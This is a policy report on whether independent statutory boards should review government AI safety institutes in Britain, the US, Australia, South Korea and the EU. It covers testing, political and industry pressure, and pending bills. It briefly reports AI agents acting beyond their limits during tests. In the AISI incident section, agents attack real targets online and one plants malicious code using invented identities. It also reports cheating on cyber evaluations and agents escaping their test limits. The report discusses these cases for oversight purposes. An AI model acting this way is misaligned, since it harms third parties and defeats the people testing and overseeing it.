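# Independent Statutory Review Boards for Government AI Safety Institutes

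## What AI safety institutes do and what a review board would examine

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as one model, a technical body inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced systems and no regulatory powers. Canada, France and Singapore created or adapted similar bodies. The European Union gave comparable testing work to its AI Office, which is also a regulator. Britain's institute (AISI) has since become the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

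The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, argued that the state should do this work because developers mostly tested their own models, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests for national security risks also required secret knowledge that only governments hold. The paper gave the institute three functions: evaluating models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The institute would not regulate anyone, certify any system as safe, or bear responsibility for a decision to release one.

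A government AI safety institute examines companies' AI models. A review board would study the institute's work and report on it, but would not run the institute or be part of its chain of command. A statutory board is created by an act of the legislature, so only another act can abolish it.

### One evaluation, from agreement to report

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its developer releases it. It requires access to the model, which most institutes have relied on developers to grant voluntarily. CAISI works through written agreements. In May 2026 NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). These provide for testing before and after release, and allow for it in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations,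 some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, because evaluators learn little about whether a model could carry out a dangerous request if it refuses.

The British institute had deeper access to development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers were receiving systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations, early safeguards and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers looked for ways around the protections, and Anthropic used their findings when it changed its defences.

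Once the testers have a model, they choose which danger to look for. The founding paper named four areas: capabilities that would help a malicious user, such as hacking or biology; effects on society; the strength of safeguards; and loss of control, where a model might deceive its operators or copy itself. The cyber evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI published in April 2026, for example, included capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden string, and longer simulated attacks on whole networks. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

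A figure like three in ten depends on choices the testers make beforehand: how many attempts to allow, how much computing power the model may use, whether it can reach the internet, and which safeguards to switch off. AISI has reported that raising the usual cap on computing power changes how capable a model appears and how fast the whole field appears to be moving. In July 2026 it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. So somebody has to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, to determine whether a success was genuine.

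According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI works with companies to strengthen safeguards based on its tests. Ministers also use the results. About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* cited AISI's finding that the model was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any it had assessed before. The letter added that frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. AISI's own post on the subject made a narrower claim, about the length of tasks that models could complete alone in what it called a "narrow cyber suite". A reviewer might want to examine how much of that qualification is kept when ministers cite test results.

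The developer still decides whether to release a model. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, describes Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI released it after AISI had tested it. On 28 September 2026, after the release, AISI published a new evaluation. In simulations, Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

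### Pressure from ministers and from companies

AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Ministers therefore control its budget and senior appointments, can rename it, and have the final say over what it publishes. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes Jade Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Her two roles let her get evidence to the top of government quickly, but they also give someone who oversees the testing a stake in policy that the results might reflect badly on.

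The American case shows that a minister can influence the terms of an institute's work. CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect the administration's AI Action Plan and directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and best practice, which gives it some reason to keep companies content.

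Governments also have their own reasons to want good news. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham pitched for AISI to take a leading role in AI regulation and safety during a trip to the United Nations in September 2026. A prime minister who has just promoted an institute abroad has little to gain from hearing that its tests are weak. Ministers therefore have the means, and sometimes a motive, to alter findings, but this is not evidence that any minister has done so.

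The institute needs models and people, and companies have both. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI, the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Weeks earlier, as Ticong points out, AISI had reported unauthorised actions by the previous version, Mythos 5. The evidence fits a White House request better than retaliation for that report. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. It also cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* concludes that Anthropic appeared to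 be following that request. In October, the White House restored UK access after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

Even if nobody meant it as a punishment, the episode shows how easily the institute could lose access to models. Testers who depend on goodwill for that access have to wonder, before they publish harsh findings, whether they will get the next model. In this case, a foreign government could also cut off access, and no British board could have overruled it.

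Recruitment is a slower source of pressure. Most testing of the most advanced models takes place inside the companies that build them, so much of the expertise is there too, and AISI recruited some of its early leaders from DeepMind. Staff who came from a developer may hope to return to one. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, has asked ministers whether they will review the rules on moves between senior public posts and large technology companies. His question followed the resignation of the chair of ARIA, a government research agency.

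Araujo and colleagues report a criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry has been productive but might affect their impartiality. This danger is usually called capture, where a public body gradually comes to serve those it is meant to examine. It can happen without bribery, because staff who share training, friends and likely future employers with the developers may also come to share their sense of which risks are acceptable.

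### Effectiveness and operational independence

An effectiveness review assesses whether an agency achieves its purposes. For AISI, it would examine whether its tests measured the dangers that matter, whether the results came early enough to change a safeguard, and whether anyone acted on them. An audit of AISI's accounts would show only whether it spent its money properly, and a compliance check would show only whether it obeyed the law.

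A review board would examine material such as the incident AISI disclosed in the summer of 2026. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent (a model acting on its own through software tools) took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Ticong, one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

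The testers had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed which simulated networks the agents could attack but did not explain what use of the open internet was allowed. It also said AISI had identified this as a possible contributing cause. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute's researchers say they were not yet sure when the agent understood it was acting in the real world.

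AISI was open about the incident and has since published an update on its security changes and an investigation of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. But these accounts come from the institute that ran the test and the companies that built the models. AISI says it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. A board reviewing the institute's effectiveness would also want to know how much time passed between the first unsanctioned action and its discovery, whether any staff had objected to the internet access, and whether the new controls work.

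Operational independence is an agency's freedom to choose its methods, reach its findings and publish them without interference, within a purpose set by elected government. A minister may tell an institute to concentrate on cyberattacks and leave bias to others, because voters elect ministers to set such purposes. But asking for a softer paragraph about one company's model is interference. Directives like the ones behind CAISI's renegotiated agreements could count as setting a purpose or as interference, depending on what they contain.

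An institute can be independent or effective without being both. Suppose its testers choose their own methods to check whether a model helps with biological weapons, and publish without asking anyone's permission, but miss the danger because they gave the model too little computing power. That institute is independent but ineffective. Now suppose the testers catch the danger and the developer repairs the safeguard before release, but a minister seeking the developer's investment suppresses the report. The institute was effective, but it was not independent. The 2026 incident looks more like the first case, because the test was weak and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a minister or a company dictated its set-up.

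A fair reviewer would also have to decide how much to expect of an institute. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) finds a large gap between laboratory evaluation and real use, where a model runs with old software nobody tested it with and is used by operators who do not fully understand it. An institute could run excellent pre-deployment tests and still miss failures that arise in these conditions. Whether such misses count against the institute depends on the purpose it was given.

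### How a review board differs from other overseers

Other types of bodies already oversee public agencies, and their work overlaps with a review board's. The table lists their usual roles, though particular laws vary.

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Review board | Examine the institute's work from outside and publish findings and recommendations | Run the institute or order it to change |
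| Governing board | Set strategy, approve plans and hold the chief executive to them | Judge the institute from outside, since it shares responsibility for the results |
| Advisory panel | Offer expert advice, usually on request | Insist on seeing documents or on getting an answer |
| National auditor | Inspect accounts and value for money across government | Give one small technical body constant, specialised attention |
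| Inspector general | Investigate waste, fraud and misconduct from within a department | Stand wholly outside the department, or set its policy |
| Parliamentary committee | Question ministers and officials in public | Follow technical work closely over months |
| Regulator of companies | Impose duties on developers and punish breaches | Assess whether the institute does its own job well |

The parliamentary committee is the closest thing to an outside examiner that AISI has faced in public. On 7 September 2026, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that the committee had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier. AISI had not confirmed the request until that week, and then proposed a date during a recess, when members would be away. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September and copied in the minister. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry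 into AI, business and the workforce, so even a prompt meeting would not have been a review of the institute's tests.

Still, committees do obtain some information. De Zoete told Byrne in a letter who had been able to use Mythos 5.1. In another letter, published by the UK Parliament, a committee presses Narayan on whether the rules for reporting incidents are adequate, after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Such questions put a minister's position on the record but do not give anyone access to the transcripts.

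### What a statute adds

A minister can create or close a review board by announcement. A board established by an act of the legislature is harder to close. The act can also give the board powers, most importantly the right to see documents and interview staff, and impose duties on others. A duty to respond requires the institute or its minister to answer the board's recommendations, usually in public and by a deadline. A duty to table a report requires that it be formally laid before parliament, which makes it public even if the minister objects.

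The right to see documents would matter more here than in most fields, because so much of the evidence is a commercial or national secret. Without that right, a board would see only what the institute chose to show it. However, developers who share models voluntarily may share less if they expect more people to see what they provide, so the law would have to hold the board to the same confidentiality rules as the institute.

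Passing a statute requires political will, which the statute itself cannot supply. In May 2025, for example, the Business and Trade Committee recommended that the British government legislate for its Industrial Strategy Advisory Council "first, and as a priority". Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises committee correspondence, reports that evidence in April 2026 from the council's chair, Clare Barclay, and from Greg Clark indicated that the council's leaders saw statutory status as essential. A later Beyond the Vote summary (2026) quotes the committee's observation that the King's speech, where the government announces its bills, had not mentioned the legislation.

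The other gap is funding, which the legislature must provide every year after it creates a board. A government that cannot abolish a board can still leave it short of staff or delay appointments to it.

A law creating the board would also not give the institute more models to test. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Mandatory testing would require a separate law that binds the companies. A review board could document the consequences of the lack of access and recommend such a law.

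## Outside checks on the institutes of Britain, Australia, South Korea and the European Union

Ministers set up Britain's AISI by announcement rather than by act of Parliament, and they have since changed its name, priorities and department in the same way. It is therefore subject only to the general legal checks that apply to any part of a British department. Australia's institute is in much the same position. South Korea and the European Union have laws that name their testing bodies, but neither law sets up a separate board to review them.

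### Britain's institute and the ministers above it

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He wrote that the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was covering through other programmes. Kyle had also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and had "instructed" AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He remained concerned that the models themselves might become a source of danger, apart from any threat from criminals or hostile states.

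Most of this counts as setting a purpose. The instruction about testing went a little further into the institute's work but left the choice of tests to the staff. The arrangements for informing Parliament were weaker. Onwurah's committee got its explanation after the announcement, and Kyle's undertaking to keep both Houses informed about AISI was a personal promise that no rule requires a successor to keep.

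AISI changed departments in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists AISI among the responsibilities that went to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector. AISI therefore shares a department with the officials who promote AI use across government. If it found a serious fault in a model the civil service had just adopted, those officials would have reason to play down the finding. The old department had a similar conflict, but AISI is now closer to the prime minister.

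That closeness can help the institute. At the end of November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that AI development might soon involve little or no human input. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked AISI to publish the letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. But the prime minister chose to ask for the letter's publication, and no law would have required him to do so if it had embarrassed the government.

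AISI is well funded for a body of its kind. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts its annual budget at about £66 million and says the government gave it £240 million in 2025. The column puts the American equivalent's budget at $10 million a year. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join. However, the Commons approves spending in broad totals for each department, so ministers could cut AISI's share without a separate vote.

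The institute has also had an advisory board. In November 2023 the government said the external advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, would advise the new institute. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; and Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister in preparing that month's AI safety summit. Ministers chose the members, some of whom were serving officials, and the board had no statutory powers.

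Clifford's later career shows how hard it could be to staff any outside body in this field. By September 2026 he had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, the government research agency. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest in her letter to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions. The same question applies to people who advise or review AISI, since developers want to hire the same few experts.

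### Who has a right to examine AISI

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, has the strongest legal right. The National Audit Act 1983 allows the auditor to examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department uses its resources, and to see the documents needed to do so. This power covers AISI because it is part of the Cabinet Office. The act does not allow the auditor to question the merits of policy objectives, so the auditor could not criticise Kyle for dropping bias but could examine whether AISI's money had bought good tests.

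That amounts to an effectiveness review, but Britain might still need something more, because the audit office has limited time for any one small body and would find it hard to maintain the necessary expertise. AISI describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. To judge whether it has succeeded, an auditor would need to know, for example, whether a model failed a biology test because it lacked the knowledge or because the testers gave it poor tools. The audit office could hire specialists for a single study, but it would be harder to keep them long enough to see whether AISI had fixed the faults they found.

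Parliamentary committees get their powers from the standing orders of each House. They can call for people and papers, but under government guidance, civil servants give evidence on behalf of ministers and at their direction. AISI's staff are civil servants, so when a committee questions them, they answer, at least formally, on the minister's behalf.

The 2026 reorganisation also made it less clear which committee should scrutinise AISI. Onwurah's committee was set up to shadow a department that no longer exists. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, is responsible for examining one department and its associated public bodies, but AISI belongs to a different department. Narayan holds posts in both departments, which gives Byrne's committee an opportunity to ask about AISI. The Cabinet Office traditionally answers to a committee on public administration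 and the constitution, which has not specialised in AI.

Byrne's committee did question the institute when it opened a long-term inquiry on 13 October 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the session, in which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked them how they worked with AISI. The institute appeared on the last panel, alongside senior government officials. Hearing from insiders first was a useful way to test the companies' claims, but the MPs had no comparable account of AISI. Its staff would find it hard to give one because, according to Mint, they work under strict non-disclosure agreements, although they talk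 privately about their worries over new AI systems. A statutory board could have the right to interview them in confidence.

### Ministers' answers on statutory powers

Before AISI was renamed, UK ministers told a Commons committee that they would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. They also promised to consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models.

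A "statutory footing" could mean an act that makes AISI permanent, obliges developers to hand over their models, or stops ministers from interfering with findings. The government's plan was mild, as it wanted the statute to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. Even so, it did not repeat the promise when members of Parliament asked about powers in 2025.

In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the technology secretary planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, did not answer yes or no, but replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, where a business or public body applies them. In October a question in the Lords raised the possibility of binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, praised the institute's research, repeated the point about existing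 regulators and added only that the government was committed to being prepared.

Narayan took the same position at first. In February 2026 he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI complemented existing regulatory regimes by giving government a deeper understanding of models, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer from April, described AISI's role as building evidence to inform government decisions. By then AISI had tested more than 30 models.

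His tone changed after AI agents broke into outside systems that summer. In August he told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to force testing before release if that became the right mechanism, ITPro reported. By October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and data, pointed out that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. The most modest measure, incident reporting, might apply only to operators of essential services that had been attacked, and not to the companies whose models carried out the attacks.

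In these exchanges, members of Parliament asked whether AISI should have more power over companies, and ministers either answered or avoided the question. Neither side raised who would check the institute if it got that power.

### The two committee reports of 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group from both Houses of Parliament, held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions before it reported on 14 September 2026. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee was most concerned with discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of challenging decisions made with AI. It concluded that the law puts too much responsibility on organisations that use AI systems and too little on the companies that build them.

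The committee wants to put AISI on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. That would address the problem Anthropic exposed when it launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. A British law might still be hard to enforce against a developer based abroad, especially one whose own government had asked it to hold models back, but it would at least make refusing to submit a model unlawful, which it is not today.

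The proposed regulator would be a separate body that would take complaints, test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, ban or withdraw systems that pose unacceptable risks, issue mandatory codes and order remedies for individuals. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said the regulator should "monitor performance". The functions that Mondaq lists all concern AI systems and the people who make, use or suffer from them, and do not include reviewing AISI, though Sobel's phrase could be read to cover the institute's performance.

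The plan would still create a second public body that tests models, which might work as an informal check. If AISI found a model safe and the regulator's tests found a serious flaw, somebody would have to explain the difference. The check would be patchy, though. The regulator would mainly look for harms to rights, while AISI looks for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so the two might rarely test for the same thing.

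The government had two months to respond. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, deals more directly with AISI's work. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting, independent verification of safety claims, legal powers to get access to models, and any power to halt a release. The MPs called AISI's work invaluable and said the country must protect its access to talent. They also stressed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

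According to SCL, a publisher of technology-law news, the committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the resulting rules. The regulator would be able to require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

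There is a good case for keeping the regulator separate from AISI, because developers may be franker with scientists who cannot punish them and the institute would not have to defend enforcement decisions in court. But the separation would also make errors in AISI's tests more serious. At present, a poor evaluation may mislead a minister or leave a safeguard unrepaired. Under the committee's plan, a regulator could halt a product worth billions of pounds because of an AISI finding, or allow a dangerous one because the institute found no problem.

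The committee partly anticipates this. SCL reports that the MPs want companies, voters and Parliament to be told who decides how much risk is acceptable, on what evidence, and how anyone can challenge the decision. A right of challenge would probably work well when AISI is too harsh, since a developer facing a ban has a strong reason to hire experts to challenge the test. It would work badly when AISI is too lenient, because the developer would be happy with the result and outsiders would seldom know enough to object. A review board would be most useful for catching the dangers AISI misses, because no company has an interest in finding them.

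*Guardrails for growth* does not list that problem among its ten gaps. The gap on independent verification concerns developers' claims about their models. SCL's account of the recommendations includes many new checks on companies but no review of AISI.

Outside Parliament, people disagree about what AISI should become, and the answer affects how much oversight it would need. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, with no regulatory role. This would give AISI more freedom from the Cabinet Office, but ministers would lose some of their control over its quality, so an outside reviewer would matter more. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn AISI into a regulator with power to enforce safety standards. Companies could then challenge its decisions in court, though judges usually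 ask whether a regulator acted lawfully and leave the science to the regulator. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute prefers a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access. It praised AISI's technical capacity but found AISI disconnected from regulatory action.

ControlAI has also drafted a bill, which Sobel introduced in the Commons in September 2026 as a private member's bill, one without government sponsorship. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes it as a ban on developing or operating artificial superintelligence and a system for monitoring the resources that might lead to it. The bill targets the technology and those who build it, not the quality of government testing.

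### Australia: an advisory body abandoned for an institute

Australia's government planned a standing group of outside experts before it planned an institute. Its May 2024 budget provided A$21.6 million over four years for a new AI advisory body and a reshaped National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI. A temporary expert group was already advising ministers on mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI, and the new body would have made outside advice permanent.

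The Australian government dropped the advisory body in 2025. That November it announced an AI safety institute inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and it later put the funding at A$29.9 million. In its National AI Plan, published in December, the government argued that existing laws and regulators could handle most harms from AI, and that the institute would provide the technical skill to spot new risks, test systems and advise those regulators. This is a fair argument for having an institute, because a part-time panel cannot run tests, but a weaker one for dropping the panel, which would have done a different job.

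Critics mainly objected that the plan abandoned the mandatory guardrails the government had proposed in 2024. Without them, Australian testers rely on developers' goodwill, as AISI's do, and ITPro describes Australia's institute as a copy of the voluntary British model. The loss of the advisory body also matters because outside advisers could have disagreed with the department in public, while the institute's staff are public servants who answer to its head.

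The advisory body, however, would have advised on policy and had no statutory right to inspect anything, so it would not have been a review board. The Auditor-General is a firmer legal check, with powers under the Auditor-General Act 1997 to conduct performance audits of the department and demand documents. Senators can also question the department's officials at regular hearings on its spending. Australia has a statutory board that assesses its financial regulators, but that board's remit does not cover the AI institute.

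### South Korea: a legal basis that leaves the minister in charge

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded research body. The AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, gave it a legal basis. Under Article 12, the minister of science and ICT *may* operate an AI safety research institute. The article lists tasks including analysing risks, studying safety policy, developing evaluation methods and criteria, and cooperating with other countries. It also allows the government to contribute to the institute's costs.

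Article 12 offers limited protection because the minister "may" run an institute but does not have to. A minister who lost interest could let it decline without breaking the act. The article also does not guarantee the institute a budget, protect its director from dismissal or give it the final say over its findings. South Korea's institute has the statutory basis that British MPs have been asking for, but it remains about as dependent on a minister as AISI is.

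Several bodies can examine South Korea's institute. The National Research Council of Science and Technology, which supervises ETRI and similar institutes, evaluates ETRI's performance as a whole, and AI safety is a small part of ETRI's work. The National Assembly questions ministries and public bodies in an annual audit, and the Board of Audit and Inspection, the national auditor, can examine how they use public money. The AI Basic Act adds a national committee under the president, but its job is to decide and coordinate AI policy. Because ministers sit on the committee, it is poorly placed to judge whether an institute has resisted pressure from them.

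### The European Union: why the scientific panel is not a reviewer

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It therefore has powers that AISI lacks, such as demanding information and evaluating a model without the developer's consent. The act also provides the office with advisory bodies, of which the scientific panel most resembles a review board.

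Article 68 of the act provides for the panel, and a 2025 Commission regulation allows it up to 60 members. Members must have current expertise in AI and be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models. They may not take instructions from anyone and must declare their interests publicly. These are good rules, and anyone drafting a law for a review board could borrow most of them.

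The panel advises the AI Office on which models pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market or the general public. It also helps develop tests and supports national authorities on request. Its most distinctive power, under Article 90, is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its powers to request information or evaluate the model.

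The panel has no role in reviewing the AI Office's work. It can ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer, but the act gives it no matching right to inspect the Office's own files. Suppose the panel warns that a new model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and the Office tests the model, finds nothing and closes the case. A reviewer would want to see the test records, ask whether the testers had enough time and skill, and report publicly on whether the Office had done its job.

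Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint panel members to carry out evaluations on its behalf. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but a panel asked to review the Office's evaluations could be judging its own members' work. The Commission also chooses the members. The panel's advice can still have value, but the panel is part of the system a reviewer would examine.

Other EU bodies check the Commission less directly. The European Court of Auditors can examine how it spends money, and the European Ombudsman can investigate maladministration, such as an unjustified refusal to release documents. The Court of Justice can overturn the Commission's decisions and cancel or change fines on developers. Companies are the most likely to bring such cases, so here too the Court would mainly review decisions challenged as too strict.

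Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 how the AI Office is functioning, whether it has sufficient powers, and whether it needs a stronger status or more resources. The Commission must then report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Of the British, South Korean and EU laws and proposals described here, this is the only one that sets a date for reviewing a testing body's effectiveness. None of them creates a separate board to carry out such a review, and the AI Office is part of the Commission that will evaluate it. The evaluation questions are also mainly about whether the Office needs more power, and none directly covers whether its tests have caught the dangers they were meant to catch.

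## Bills in the US Congress and the oversight they would place on the American institute

Congress has never formally authorised the American institute, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, but a commerce secretary could rename it again, or give it a different job, without a vote in Congress.

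Six proposals from 2026 deal with CAISI or with the testing and auditing around it. Four would write CAISI into law. None would create an independent board to review its work.

### CAISI's position without a statute

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's new testing agreements. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer links Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, but reports no official reason for the June decision.

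CAISI kept testing models, but this had little effect on policy. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's latest models days before export controls took them offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do. According to Transformer, White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders then fought over the decision, and the test results had little influence on it.

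Supporters of a statute mostly argue that it would provide continuity. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has sponsored four of the six proposals, told a House hearing that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to start a new agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that CAISI should be in law, but said it should concentrate on standards, which he described as NIST's strength. By July he was also stressing model testing. A statute would help settle how much CAISI should focus on each. A reviewer would need to know this, because an institute meant to write standards could do that very well while its tests missed serious dangers.

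Transformer argues that a statute would also protect CAISI from political influence. Comparing the bills' texts with the events of April, May and June is a good way to check that claim.

### The proposals and their sponsors

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has advanced furthest. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text prepared for that vote, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), keeps CAISI inside NIST and renames it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. A sunset clause ends the provision five years after enactment.

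Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks $20 million is too little. According to Roll Call, he offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer's sources give a procedural reason: a House rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Kratsios has since told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". The bill would also let CAISI hire no more than 15 specialists under special pay rules.

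The most ambitious plan for CAISI is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would also license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check the developers of the most powerful models. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, and its section on CAISI would expire three years after enactment.

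DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, although two Democrats besides Trahan had backed it. Transformer attributes the opposition to a clause overriding state laws that most Democrats found too broad. Some companies disliked the auditing and data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors then began moving parts of the draft as separate bills.

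One of those is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It keeps the draft's duties for developers and their auditors but has a new official run the system. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as referred to two House committees.

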